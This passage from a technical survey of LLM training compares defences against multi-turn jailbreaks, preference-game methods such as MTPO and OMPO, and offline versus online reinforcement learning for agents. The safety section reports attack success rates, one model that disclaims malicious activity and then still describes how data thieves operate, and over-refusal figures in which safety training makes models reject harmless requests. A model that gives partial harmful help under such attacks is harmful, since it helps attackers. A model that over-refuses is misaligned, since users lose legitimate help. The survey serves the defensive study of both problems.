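
If h is 50 times c, the threshold is about 2%. The model should then answer the second question if one in a thousand people who ask it has a harmful aim, and refuse the third if half of those who ask it do.

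A set of attack conversations cannot supply p, because every user in it is an attacker. The published methods choose the turn in other ways:

- Ren and colleagues have a judge model find the first harmful reply in a successful attack, and put a refusal there.
- Yan, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *MUSE*, add earlier turns. They simulate many attacks with a tree search and mark a turn as risky if enough of the attacks passing through it succeed. The model then writes a safer version of its reply.
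- Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MTSA*, rewrite the replies in harmful turns, continue the conversation from both versions and score how each one ends.
- Ma and colleagues reward only the last turn. When they spread the reward over all turns, the model refused less but became less safe.

The first approach is the simplest, but the harmful replies came from a different model, and the trained model might go wrong at an earlier or later turn. The tree search can find a turn that makes later harm more likely, but a high score for that turn does not mean that most people asking the question are attackers, so a careful, helpful answer is a better choice for the preferred response than a refusal. With any method, the judge should see only the conversation up to the turn being judged, because later questions can make an earlier one look suspicious.

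### What the main studies found

*Red Queen* (Jiang, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) introduces RED QUEEN GUARD, a set of 11,200 DPO pairs. The set uses 20 successful attacks for each combination of 40 scenarios and 14 categories of harm, and Llama-3.1-405B wrote the safe replies.

Ren and colleagues created SafeMTData, a dataset of 1,680 dialogues based on 600 harmful instructions. They used it for supervised fine-tuning, with two ordinary examples for each safety example.

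MTSA trains an attacking model and a defending model against each other for three rounds. Each round uses 600 harmful goals and 1,000 harmless prompts, and the conversations have up to five turns. The defender learns with REFUEL's squared loss, using rewards that combine safety and helpfulness.

MUSE-D, the defence of Yan and colleagues, uses the ordinary DPO loss on pairs from both final and risky earlier turns.

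| Training | Model | Attack | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RED QUEEN GUARD | Llama-3.1-8B | Red Queen | 19.8% | 1.2% |
| RED QUEEN GUARD | Llama-3.1-70B | Red Queen | 37.9% | 1.3% |
| RED QUEEN GUARD | Llama-3.1-405B | Red Queen | 50.2% | 0.1% |
| SafeMTData | Llama-3-8B | ActorBreaker | 78.0% | 32.0% |
| MTSA | Zephyr-7B | Its own attacker | 74.5% | 23.5% |
| MTSA | Zephyr-7B | ActorAttack | 43.5% | 12.5% |
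| MTSA | Zephyr-7B | Red Queen | 57.5% | 19.5% |
| MUSE-D | Llama-3-8B | Its own attacker | 36.0% | 1.5% |
| MUSE-D | Qwen2.5-7B | Its own attacker | 78.5% | 47.5% |

RED QUEEN GUARD has the most impressive figures but the easiest test, because Jiang and colleagues tested only new conversations from the same collection of attacks. Their abstract reports an attack success rate below 1%, but only the largest model reached it. When they added 11,500 pairs from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, the 70-billion-parameter model still gave harmful help in 26.0% of attacks. They suspect that the two datasets have conflicting aims and that the human labels are inconsistent.

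Guo and colleagues tested MTSA on attacks developed by other groups, and each round of training made those attacks succeed less often. The attacks were not entirely new to the model, however, because Guo and colleagues had based their own attacker's strategies on a review of existing methods. Their judge also counts an attack as successful only if the reply scores 5 out of 5 for harm. It gave a 2 to a reply in which the trained model says that it cannot condone malicious activity and then describes how data thieves proceed.

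MUSE-D's attacks and preference pairs came from Llama-3-8B, which may be why training on them protected Qwen less well. Compared with standard DPO, MUSE-D's largest gain was against ActorAttack on Qwen, where the attack success rate was 14.5%, versus 38.5% with standard DPO. In the other eight comparisons, MUSE-D's attack success rate was 0.5 to 7 percentage points lower.

### Refusals and lost ability

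Over-refusal means rejecting a request that looks unsafe but is harmless. In *X-Boundary*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured it after training three models on SafeMTData. For DPO, they added harmful replies as the rejected responses. They also tested their own method, X-Boundary, which separates the model's internal representations of harmful and harmless requests. The table averages their results over three multi-turn attacks and four tests of over-refusal.

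| Measure and training | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, no training | 39.2% | 59.2% | 53.2% |
| Attack success, supervised | 9.3% | 15.0% | 25.8% |
| Attack success, DPO | 12.2% | 24.7% | 30.5% |
| Attack success, X-Boundary | 9.2% | 13.7% | 14.5% |
| Wrong refusals, no training | 9.4% | 8.2% | 12.1% |
| Wrong refusals, supervised | 37.2% | 46.7% | 45.9% |
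| Wrong refusals, DPO | 26.7% | 22.8% | 30.5% |
| Wrong refusals, X-Boundary | 14.8% | 11.9% | 19.8% |

Supervised fine-tuning blocked more attacks than DPO on average, but it also made every model refuse more harmless requests on every over-refusal test. Part of its apparent safety may come from refusing more requests of all kinds. X-Boundary did better on both measures, so blocking more attacks does not have to mean refusing more harmless requests. The over-refusal tests use prompts chosen to look suspicious, and a model would refuse a much smaller share of ordinary requests.

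Supervised training also lowered the three models' scores on HumanEval, a programming test, by 4 to 7 points, while DPO lowered them by at most 1.2. In Ren and colleagues' own experiment, the HumanEval score fell from 58.5 to 52.4 and the score on grade-school mathematics from 77.9 to 73.3. Using only 500 of the safety dialogues gave nearly the same protection (34% attack success instead of 32%) and lowered both scores by about half as much.

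The other main studies provide less evidence about over-refusal. Jiang and colleagues found little change in reasoning and instruction following, but did not test for over-refusal. Guo and colleagues report that over-refusal on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, fell from 28.3% to 23.1% for the Zephyr model. Elsewhere they report a 5.62% increase in over-refusal, possibly on a different set of prompts.

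*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) describes two kinds of remedy for over-refusal. Some methods train the model to distinguish more clearly between harmful and harmless requests, while others adjust specific parts of the model's internal activity.

### Attacks unlike those in training

Ma and colleagues trained every method on the same data, which makes their comparison more useful than the separate studies. The training data covered five kinds of attack. The tests included three sets of conversations with other kinds of attack, and people wrote one of those sets. In the table below, the first column for each model shows the average of all five safety tests.

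| Training | Llama-3.1-8B: safe replies | Human-written attacks | Wrong refusals (XSTest) | Qwen3-8B: safe replies | Human-written attacks | Wrong refusals (XSTest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.9% | 38.0% | 10.0% | 46.1% | 22.3% | 7.2% |
| Supervised | 75.9% | 55.1% | 14.0% | 59.9% | 35.6% | 17.6% |
| DPO | 69.4% | 46.7% | 10.4% | 80.2% | 53.6% | 26.0% |
| MTSA | 69.2% | 47.1% | 10.8% | 84.8% | 70.9% | 38.4% |
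| MUSE-D | 67.2% | 45.3% | 8.4% | 85.7% | 61.5% | 20.4% |
| X-Boundary | 86.3% | 52.0% | 16.8% | 64.6% | 27.4% | 18.8% |
| ShallowDefend, rule as reward | 90.4% | 58.5% | 20.4% | 93.4% | 75.2% | 26.4% |
| ShallowDefend, judge as reward | 92.9% | 71.1% | 21.6% | 87.6% | 63.1% | 16.8% |

With ShallowDefend, the model first assesses the user's intent, then writes down whether to comply or refuse, and then replies. Reinforcement learning rewards either the correct decision or a reply that a judge model accepts. It gave the safest results, but even the best model failed against about a quarter of the human-written attacks.

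The rankings of the other methods depend on the model. DPO did worse than supervised training on Llama and much better on Qwen. MTSA's scoring of later turns made no difference on Llama. On Qwen, it raised safety above DPO's level but increased wrong refusals from 26.0% to 38.4%. This comparison used MTSA's preference training without its rounds of attack and defence. The settings may also explain some of the differences, because Ma and colleagues had to change every baseline's configuration for Qwen.

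Among newer work, *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety* (2026) provides 11,270 training dialogues, each with several images, and 500 examples of refusals. *Defending Against Multi-Turn Distributed Intent*, a post about work by Shen, Wei and others, presents TurnGate, which monitors each turn for a harmful aim spread over the conversation. The post reports that TurnGate defends strongly against attackers who change their approach during the conversation, with few wrong refusals.

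### What a fair evaluation includes

Attack success rates from different papers are not comparable. For the same original Llama-3-8B and nominally the same attack, Ren and colleagues report 79%, Lu and colleagues 58.5%, and Yan and colleagues 14%. The number of attempts, the attacking model and the judge can all change the result. A fair test therefore runs the original and trained models under identical conditions.

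Tests should include at least one attack unrelated to the training data and at least one attacker that adapts to the trained model's replies. Ma and colleagues replayed scripted attacks, which continue as planned even after a refusal, when a person could try something else. They name adaptive attackers as an open limitation.

The judge also needs checking. Jiang and colleagues found that four existing judges agreed with human labels between 33% and 71% of the time on a sample of 100 replies. A new prompt written for this kind of reply raised agreement to 96%. Reporting replies that give partial harmful help separately would also show cases like MTSA's reply about data theft.

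The harmless half of the test should include long conversations on the same sensitive topics, since single prompts cannot show whether the model refuses harmless requests more often when the conversation is long. Coding and mathematics tests can show whether training has weakened other abilities. Another useful comparison is the untrained model with instructions added to its prompt. ShallowDefend's instructions alone raised the untrained Qwen model's rate of safe replies from 46.1% to about 71%, but they also raised its rate of wrong refusals on XSTest from 7.2% to between 10.0% and 14.8%.

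## Online methods that learn from preferences between whole conversations

Most methods so far assume that each conversation has a score and that raters tend to prefer the one with the higher score, as in the Bradley–Terry model. Some researchers drop this assumption because a group of people can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Without scores, a policy can only be judged against another policy, so these methods also replace the fixed dataset with new conversations between the latest policy and its user.

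### Preferences that run in a circle

Suppose the rail assistant can be brief, thorough or warm for a whole dialogue, and the raters form three groups of equal size. The first group likes brief best, then thorough, then warm. The second likes thorough best, then warm, then brief. The third likes warm best, then brief, then thorough. Two thirds of raters then prefer brief to thorough, but the same share prefer thorough to warm and warm to brief.

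No set of scores can reproduce this, because brief would need a higher score than thorough, thorough a higher score than warm, and warm a higher score than brief. A Bradley–Terry model still produces scores, but they depend on which dialogues are in the data. Suppose the reference policy is brief 80% of the time and thorough or warm 10% each. Most comparisons between two of its dialogues in different styles then include a brief one. Brief usually loses to warm and beats thorough, so the best-fitting scores are 0.48 for warm, 0 for brief and −0.48 for thorough. Training on these scores with β = 0.1 makes the assistant warm 94% of the time, and a policy that is always thorough would beat this assistant in 65% of comparisons.

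An assistant that picks each style a third of the time is harder to beat. Against a brief rival, it wins half the comparisons when it is brief, a third when it is thorough and two thirds when it is warm, which averages to half. The average is the same against the other two styles, so no rival can beat it more than half the time.

A policy π* with this property is a Nash equilibrium of the preference game, in which two policies each write a conversation from the same prompt and a rater picks the better one:

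P(π* beats π) ≥ 1/2 for every rival π

*Direct Nash Optimization* (2024) also calls it the minimax winner or von Neumann winner. This winner is a useful target when the model cannot tell the raters apart. If the opening message revealed the rater's group, the assistant could give each group its favourite style and beat the even mixture 83% of the time.

*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) cites a theoretical result that such circles are likely under one standard type of preference model. It is less clear how often they occur between real conversations.

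### Multi-turn Preference Optimization

Lang and colleagues developed Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO) to find this equilibrium for whole conversations. A preference model compares two conversations with the same prompt after both have ended. The policy π tries to maximize

P(π beats π′) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + β · KL(π′ ‖ π_ref)

where π′ is the rival and each KL divergence is summed over the turns. With these penalties, the game has exactly one equilibrium.

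In self-play, the rival is a copy of the current policy π_k. The Q-value of a turn is

Q_k(s, y) = average of [chance that the finished conversation beats one by π_k] − β · [KL divergences from this turn on]

The current policy writes both the rest of the conversation and the rival conversation. The rival starts from the opening message rather than from s, so a turn gets a high Q-value only if it leads to a better conversation than the policy usually produces.

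The policy then changes by mirror descent, a step that raises the average Q-value but carries a penalty for moving away from the current policy. MTPO adds the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. With step size η, the solution in each state is

π_k₊₁(y|s) is proportional to π_ref(y|s)^(βη) · π_k(y|s)^(1−βη) · exp(η · Q_k(s, y))

For example, if two possible turns have Q-values of 0.6 and 0.4 and η = 5, the exponential multiplies the odds of the first by e, or about 2.7. The other two factors pull the odds back towards the reference policy.

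At the equilibrium, the update no longer changes the policy. Setting π_k₊₁ and π_k both equal to π* and solving gives

π*(y|s) is proportional to π_ref(y|s) · exp(Q*(s, y)/β)

This has the same form as DPO's best policy, with a Q-value in place of the reward. In DPO, a recorded preference directly measures the difference between two rewards. Here, Q* is the chance of beating the equilibrium policy. Old conversations generated by other policies don't measure that chance, so MTPO has to estimate the Q-values again after each update.

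The penalty also moves the equilibrium away from the even mixture. In the three-style example, starting from the same reference policy, the results are:

| Policy | Brief | Thorough | Warm | Best rival's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 80% | 10% | 10% | 62% |
| Equilibrium, β = 0.1 | 63% | 7% | 30% | 59% |
| Equilibrium, β = 0.01 | 34% | 29% | 37% | 51% |
| Equilibrium, no penalty | 33% | 33% | 33% | 50% |

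With β = 0.1, a rival can still win well over half the comparisons. Its advantage disappears only when its own penalty is counted against it.

### From the formula to training

Lang and colleagues approximate the update with neural networks. Each training step works like this:

1. The current model and a simulated user produce two conversations from the same prompt.
2. The preference model estimates the chance that the first is better.
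3. A critic, another name for a value network, helps estimate how much better or worse each turn was than expected.
4. A policy-gradient update raises or lowers the probability of each turn accordingly, with a penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

They leave out the term that keeps the new policy near the current one. They also train the preference model beforehand on a fixed set of comparisons, so only the conversations are new. If the policy starts to produce conversations unlike those in that set, the preference model may misjudge them, as a reward model might.

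A variant called MTPO-τ uses a mixture of the current and reference policies for self-play. Lang and colleagues suspect that this helps because a nearly deterministic policy produces conversations too similar for a comparison to be informative.

Their convergence proof covers the exact update in the tabular setting, where the policy has a separate probability for every turn in every state and the Q-values are known. For conversations of H turns and Q-values no larger than M in size, the policy after k updates satisfies

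KL(π* ‖ π_k) ≤ 32 · H · M² / (β² · (k + 1))

The guarantee applies to the latest policy, so there is no need to average over the earlier ones. It also holds when observations are random, because the Q-values average over them, as in REFUEL.

The bound is too loose to predict training time. With H = 10, β = 0.1 and M = 1, it equals 32,000/(k + 1). Lang and colleagues also show that the reference policy, where training starts, is already within 1/(2β) = 5 of the equilibrium, so the bound improves on this limit only after about 6,400 updates. M may also be far larger than 1 for real text.

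### Tutoring and car sales

Lang and colleagues created Education Dialogue, in which a teacher model explains a topic such as photosynthesis to a simulated student. The teacher doesn't know at the start how the student prefers to learn, such as through hands-on activities. Gemini Ultra wrote the original dialogues and supplied the preferences, and small T5 models learned to play the teacher and the student.

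Two kinds of baseline learned from comparisons between single turns. In the first, the judge predicted which of two replies would lead to a better conversation. In the second, a continuation was sampled for each reply and the judge compared the finished conversations, as in the branching procedure described earlier. Each kind included one model trained by RLHF and another trained by Nash-MD, a single-turn method for finding the equilibrium. A third kind of baseline, multi-turn RLHF, used the same optimizer as MTPO but scored whole conversations with a Bradley–Terry reward model.

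The table shows how often each multi-turn method beat each opponent, with Flan-T5 XL as the judge:

| Opponent | Multi-turn RLHF | MTPO | MTPO-τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 78.8% | 90.9% | 90.7% |
| RLHF, predicted effect of a turn | 60.1% | 60.8% | 64.6% |
| Nash-MD, predicted effect of a turn | 67.2% | 71.9% | 75.8% |
| RLHF, continued conversations | 59.2% | 60.4% | 63.4% |
| Nash-MD, continued conversations | 55.0% | 70.2% | 73.0% |
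| Multi-turn RLHF | – | 56.7% | 58.8% |

The results show a clearer benefit from comparing whole conversations than from dropping the Bradley–Terry model. With single-turn labels, Nash-MD lost to RLHF. Lang and colleagues attribute this to inaccurate turn-level preferences, since Nash-MD moves further from the reference policy as it optimizes toward the equilibrium of a faulty preference model. MTPO's lead over multi-turn RLHF is also uncertain, because its win rate varied by about 5 points between pairs of training runs.

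Gemini Ultra preferred MTPO-τ to multi-turn RLHF in 71.2% of comparisons for the 770-million-parameter teacher and 86.1% for the 3-billion-parameter one. These margins are much larger, but Gemini Ultra also supplied the training preferences, so they mainly measure how well the teacher learned to match them.

The eight models in the Flan-T5 test form a single ranking in which each model beats every model below it, so the test shows no preference cycles among the trained policies. There could still be cycles among individual conversations.

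Preferences in the second task, Car Dealer, do follow the Bradley–Terry model. The trained model sells a car to a simulated customer, and the sale prices in two conversations determine the chance that one is preferred to the other. Ordinary reinforcement learning with direct access to the prices scored 58.4, and MTPO scored 57.1 using only the preferences implied by the prices. MTPO scored 58.6 and multi-turn RLHF 53.2 when both learned from a set of preference data.

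Circular preferences cannot explain that last gap. Lang and colleagues suggest that a preference model may generalize better than a reward model, which would be a practical reason to compare conversations directly even when scores exist. Neither task included a DPO baseline, so the results do not show how MTPO compares with the multi-turn DPO losses.

### Optimistic Multi-step Preference Optimization

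While MTPO compares conversations only at the end, *Multi-Step Alignment as Markov Games* (Wu, Viano and colleagues, 2025) compares them after every turn. Two copies of the policy hold separate conversations from the same prompt. At each turn, each copy's payoff is the probability that a rater prefers its conversation so far to the other copy's, and each copy maximizes the sum of its payoffs over all turns. This is a Markov game, a decision process in which the payoff depends on two players, here the two copies.

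The sum rewards conversations that look good throughout. Suppose asking a clarifying question wins only 20% of comparisons after the first turn, because raters would rather have an answer, but wins 70% after the second. Its total is 0.9, below the 1.0 that an even match would give, so the game favours answering at once. MTPO would count only the 70%.

Wu and colleagues first derive a plain mirror descent method, called MPO, and then Optimistic Multi-step Preference Optimization (OMPO). A plain step responds to the rival's latest policy, which will itself have changed by the next round. The optimistic step assumes that the latest change will continue. For a conversation with one turn, the update is

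π_k₊₁(y|s) is proportional to π_k(y|s) · exp( η · [2 · P(y beats π_k) − P(y beats π_k₋₁)] )

If the thorough style would have beaten the previous policy 38% of the time and would beat the current one 40% of the time, the update uses 42%. For longer conversations, OMPO applies the same idea to occupancy measures. Unlike MTPO, OMPO does not penalize moving away from a fixed reference policy.

An ε-approximate equilibrium is a policy against which no rival can gain more than ε. MPO reaches one in a number of updates proportional to 1/ε², and OMPO in a number proportional to 1/ε. Making ε ten times smaller therefore takes 100 times as many updates with MPO but ten times as many with OMPO. The 2026 journal version keeps this result for OMPO. In ten random gridworlds, small artificial environments where exact calculation is possible, OMPO came very close to the equilibrium after 100 updates, while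 MPO needed 2,000.

These guarantees apply to an average of all the policies during training and assume exact updates. They also do not account for the data needed to learn the preferences. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that most such analyses assume the preference game is known.

### What OMPO does with language models

The version for language models simplifies the method. At each turn it samples five replies to the same history, and a preference model estimates how often each one wins. A squared loss fits the log-ratios to these win rates. This version replaces the partition function with a constant, as *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024) did in SPPO, a method for single replies. For dialogue, the win rate covers only the conversation up to the current reply. The model trains on fresh histories,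 but the loss does not measure how a reply affects later turns.

Wu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct for three rounds on conversations from MT-Bench-101, a test of skills such as remembering earlier details and correcting mistakes. GPT-4o mini rated the results from 1 to 10. The model scored 6.22 before training.

| Training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on whole conversations | 6.36 | 6.33 | 5.39 |
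| SPPO on whole conversations | 6.48 | 6.54 | 6.58 |
| DPO on single turns | 6.43 | 6.55 | 6.44 |
| MPO | 6.63 | 6.74 | 6.73 |
| OMPO | Same as MPO | 6.74 | 6.78 |

MPO and OMPO did better than both forms of DPO, which also got worse with further training. But OMPO's advantage over MPO was only 0.04, so its faster convergence in theory made little difference over three rounds. OMPO improved the model most at rewriting earlier answers in a new format, where the score rose from 6.48 to 7.64. On proactive interaction, which tests whether the model asks questions to keep a conversation going, the score rose only from 5.64 to 5.95.

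In a separate test on MT-Bench-101, judging a reply by the finished conversation gave worse results than judging it immediately. Wu and colleagues explain that successive questions in these dialogues are often unrelated, so later answers only add noise. This makes MT-Bench-101 a weak test of planning over several turns. The finding is consistent with the Education Dialogue results, where a teacher's early turns affect how the student responds.

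For mathematics, they trained Qwen2-7B-Instruct and compared it with Step-DPO, the method that trains on the first wrong step:

| Training | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 55.4% |
| Step-DPO, errors located by GPT-4 | 86.8% | 58.4% |
| Step-DPO, labels from a preference model | 87.5% | 56.2% |
| MPO | 87.3% | 57.9% |
| OMPO | 87.8% | 57.9% |

OMPO roughly matched the original Step-DPO without needing correct answers or GPT-4 to find errors. The differences between the trained models are too small to rank them reliably.

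### Comparing conversations at larger scale

Newer systems use comparisons for larger tasks, but mostly to rank an agent's runs rather than to find an equilibrium. In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) train agents for open-ended work such as planning trips. They found that a judge scoring runs one at a time gives good runs nearly the same score, often between 0.8 and 0.9, with random variation about as large as the differences between runs. GRPO divides by the spread of scores in a group, so it can amplify this noise. ArenaRL instead has the judge compare whole runs in pairs, including their reasoning and tool calls, and uses the resulting ranking for reinforcement learning.

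Comparing every pair among 16 runs takes 120 comparisons. ArenaRL uses 30: it first compares 15 runs with a reference run to set the starting positions, then holds a knockout tournament of 15 matches. According to the paper, the ranking is nearly as accurate as one from all pairs. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026), which trains models to write long texts, reports a smaller reduction, with 21 judge calls per prompt instead of 28 and 68 hours of training instead of 89.

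Comparisons can also distinguish between runs that get the same test result. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compares a software agent's failed runs by their progress and its successful runs by how cleanly they worked. These comparisons could provide a training signal when every run in a group fails or every run succeeds.

Some of these systems convert the comparisons into scores. *Reasoning Arena* (2026) compares each new solution with three earlier ones and then fits a Bradley–Terry model to the results, because raw win rates would depend on which solutions it was compared with. The fitted scores can't represent a cycle of preferences, in which A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

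The same happens in the practical version of Direct Nash Optimization, which Tsai and colleagues tested on single replies. A judge scores each reply separately, and the model trains with DPO on pairs whose scores differ widely. Over three rounds, Llama 3.1 8B's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4o rose from 31.7% to 45.3%. GPT-4o was also the teacher and the judge. Tsai and colleagues say that the theory's guarantees do not apply to this version, and separate scores cannot represent circular preferences.

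These results are evidence that fresh samples and comparisons between runs help at larger scale, but not that finding the equilibrium itself helps. No published work seems to have tested MTPO or OMPO on large models.

### What the theory gains and what it costs

Compared with offline multi-turn DPO, MTPO has a theory that allows circular preferences and random user replies, and it trains on data generated by the policy as it changes. But training is more complicated, because MTPO adds a critic, a preference model and a simulated user to the two models that DPO needs. At the speed Lang and colleagues report, 50,000 training steps would take almost six days on 16 TPU chips, even though the largest model had only 3 billion parameters.

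As with openings A and B earlier, the option that wins more often can be worse on average, which is dangerous when failures are rare but severe. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (Yu, 2026) compares an action that always earns 0 with one that earns 1 with probability 0.9 and −20 otherwise, an average of −1.1. An assistant trained this way could accept an occasional disastrous booking for slightly better service the rest of the time. Numerical scores or a separate limit on harmful outcomes are safer when losses differ this much.

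However, judges may be better at comparing runs than at scoring them. In Yu's simulated control tasks, language-model judges were 7 to 10 percentage points more accurate when they compared two runs than when they scored each one separately. Their accuracy was close to chance when two failed runs were almost equally bad, and such pairs are common early in training.

Before abandoning scores, a developer can test whether they fit raters' preferences. The test needs three finished conversations from the same prompt and about 200 judgments by different raters for each pair. If the first conversation beats the second 67% of the time and the second beats the third 67% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that the first will beat the third 80% of the time. A result near 80% supports using scores, while a result below 50% means the preferences form a circle. One set of three conversations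 is weak evidence, so the test should cover several prompts. If circles are rare, multi-turn RLHF or REFUEL can also train on fresh conversations, without searching for an equilibrium.

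## Offline preference training against online reinforcement learning

MTPO and other online methods keep collecting new conversations while the model learns. Offline preference training uses runs that already exist, sometimes with a few large batches of new ones. Online training usually costs more. Several studies compare the results of the two, but most change more than one thing at a time.

### What a fair comparison holds equal

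A fair comparison starts both methods from the same model and scores them with the same reward on the same test tasks. It also gives both methods the same number of environment runs, counting expert demonstrations and any continuations run only to label turns. Equal runs do not guarantee equal compute, because an offline method can train on the same runs many times, so a study should report both runs and compute. The researchers should also try about as many settings for the baseline as for their own method.

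"DPO or reinforcement learning" sounds like one choice, but it combines three. The data can be fixed or fresh. The feedback can be a preference between two runs or a score for each run. The method can give every turn in a run the same credit, or it can estimate what each turn contributed, for example with a critic. The methods described so far mix these options freely:

| Method | Data | Feedback | Separate credit for each turn |
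|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on recorded runs | Fixed | Pairs | No |
| OREO | Fixed | Scores | Learned value model |
| ETO | New failures each round | Pairs | No |
| REFUEL | New each round | Score differences | Sampled continuations |
| GRPO | New at each update | Scores | No |
| PPO | New at each update | Scores | Learned critic |

A few studies isolate the effect of fresh data by using DPO for both online and offline training. In the REFUEL experiments, DPO did better with fresh replies and histories. *How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (2026) gave online and offline DPO the same number of scored samples, though the task was predicting a protein's structure. With 100 samples, the two did about equally well. With 1,000, online DPO reached an average structural similarity of 0.708 out of 1, while offline DPO stayed between 0.55 and 0.57 at every sample size.

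*CroCo* (2026) found the opposite when it trained a 9-billion-parameter language model and tested it on Danish tasks. Offline DPO raised the average score by about 0.6 points, while online DPO changed it by at most 0.2 points. The paper attributes the difference to online training, which let the model exploit errors in the reward model that scored its replies. Fresh data therefore seem most useful when the budget is large and the reward is hard to exploit.

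### Multi-turn DPO and SWEET-RL

*SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduced ColBench, a benchmark in which an assistant and a simulated person produce code or a web page together. In the programming tasks, the assistant sees a short description of a Python function and has up to ten rounds to ask the simulated person, who can see the reference code, about the details. The assistant succeeds if its function passes all ten hidden tests. In the design tasks, the simulated person describes how the assistant's page differs from a reference page, and the final score measures how similar the two pages look.

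These are the results with Llama-3.1-8B. A design counts as a win if it is closer to the reference page than GPT-4o's design.

| Training | Programming, success rate | Design, win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 33.8% |
| Fine-tuning on successful runs | 28.2% | 38.6% |
| Multi-turn DPO | 34.4% | 42.8% |
| SWEET-RL | 40.4% | 48.2% |

Despite its name, SWEET-RL is also an offline method here. Every method learned from the same recorded conversations, 15,000 for programming and 6,000 for design. Zhou and colleagues left out PPO because it needs new conversations, which are expensive to collect from real people. SWEET-RL has three steps:

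1. Pair recorded conversations about the same task by their final reward, and train a critic on the pairs. The critic can see the reference solution, which the assistant never sees.
2. At each turn of the recorded conversations, sample 16 replies from the assistant and score them with the critic.
3. Pick one reply from the better half and one from the worse half, and train the assistant on this pair with the ordinary DPO loss.

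SWEET-RL's critic for programming also learns through a DPO-style loss. Its score for a turn is the turn's log-ratio divided by the number of tokens, and the loss compares the sums of these scores over two conversations. The six-point gap is therefore between two offline methods that learn from preferences. Unlike the other method, SWEET-RL samples new replies and gives each turn its own credit.

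SWEET-RL's gain depends on the reference solution. Without it, SWEET-RL's success rate was 31.2%, below multi-turn DPO's 34.4%. With 1,000 test tasks, each rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the difference could be chance, but there is no sign that a critic helps by itself. SWEET-RL also did worse than multi-turn DPO when both had only 3,000 conversations, because the critic needs enough data to become reliable.

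Another result supports training on old logs. Zhou and colleagues trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama on conversations generated by the 8-billion-parameter one. Imitating the successful runs lowered the larger model's success rate on programming tasks from 35.0% to 31.9%, while multi-turn DPO raised it to 41.8% and SWEET-RL to 45.6%. A stronger model can therefore learn from comparisons between a weaker model's runs even when imitating those runs makes it worse.

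### PPO and two kinds of DPO in CollabLLM

*CollabLLM* includes a direct comparison with PPO. To score a reply, it simulates three continuations of the conversation, each up to two further turns long. The reward combines task success, a penalty for length and a judge model's rating of how well the assistant engages the user. *CollabLLM* trains Llama-3.1-8B and uses GPT-4o-mini as the simulated user.

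| Training | Documents, overlap with target | Code, pass rate | Mathematics, accuracy | Interactivity, average of the three tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 | 9.3 | 11.0 | 37.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 35.2 | 11.7 | 13.5 | 56.0 |
| Offline DPO | 36.4 | 12.3 | 15.5 | 59.6 |
| Online DPO | 36.8 | 13.0 | 16.5 | 68.0 |
| PPO | 38.5 | 14.0 | 13.0 | 56.9 |

PPO did best on documents and code, and online DPO did best on mathematics and interactivity. On the 200 mathematics problems, online DPO solved seven more than PPO and two more than offline DPO. The clearest difference is in interactivity, but the reward included a judge model's rating of engagement, so a higher score may partly reflect features that judge models rate highly.

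Online DPO continued from the offline DPO model, while PPO continued from the supervised one. GPT-4o wrote the assistant's replies for the offline data, whereas the online methods learned from the model's own replies. Offline DPO ran for eight passes over its data, PPO for five and online DPO for one. Because of these differences, the table can't be used to rank the algorithms, though it does show that a round of online DPO can improve a model after offline DPO. The paper's study with 201 people doesn't help rank them either, because it compared CollabLLM only with untrained assistants.

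### How well did PPO do on ETO's tasks?

On WebShop, Shi and colleagues report a reward of 0.642 for PPO and 0.698 for their rerun of ETO. They copied the PPO score from Song and colleagues, who found a smaller gap in their own experiments, with ETO at 0.674.

PPO did much worse on the other tasks. It lowered the reward after supervised fine-tuning from 60.0 to 22.1 on seen household tasks, from 67.2 to 29.1 on unseen household tasks, and from 67.4 to 59.4 on seen science tasks. Song and colleagues blame the instability of reinforcement learning, especially when the only reward is success or failure.

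The paper does not report PPO's learning rate, its batch size or how many runs it collected. The fall from 60.0 to 22.1 looks like a training failure, which testing saved versions of the model on held-out tasks would have revealed early. Later online methods learned the same household tasks with a reward based only on success or failure, so that kind of reward cannot by itself explain the fall. These results are fair evidence that PPO was hard to get working in early 2024, but they only weakly support the claim that DPO is the better method.

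### Online agents since 2025

GRPO gives every turn of a run the same credit. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) adds a second comparison, between individual actions. Its method, GiGPO, finds pages or rooms that several runs visited, or that one run visited more than once, and compares what happened after each action taken there.

Suppose two shopping runs reach the same page of search results. In the first run, the agent opens the wrong product, goes back, opens the right one and buys it for a reward of 1. In the second, it clicks to the next page and never finds the product. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, opening the right product is worth 0.90, opening the wrong one 0.73 and going to the next page 0. Subtracting the average leaves +0.36, +0.19 and −0.54. This ranks the three actions correctly, although opening the wrong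 product still gets some positive credit because that run eventually succeeded. GiGPO combines this credit with GRPO's score for the whole run.

The method gets some of the benefit of branching without sampling extra continuations. It suits web pages and simulated homes, where agents often return to the same place and the different actions they take there can be compared. Dialogue offers few such comparisons because the full history of a conversation almost never repeats.

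Feng and colleagues report that GiGPO improves on GRPO by more than 12% on ALFWorld and more than 9% on WebShop. *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reran several methods with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Success rates on ALFWorld were 75.8% for GRPO, 85.5% for GiGPO, 87.8% for a later variant called HGPO and 90.1% for the paper's own method.

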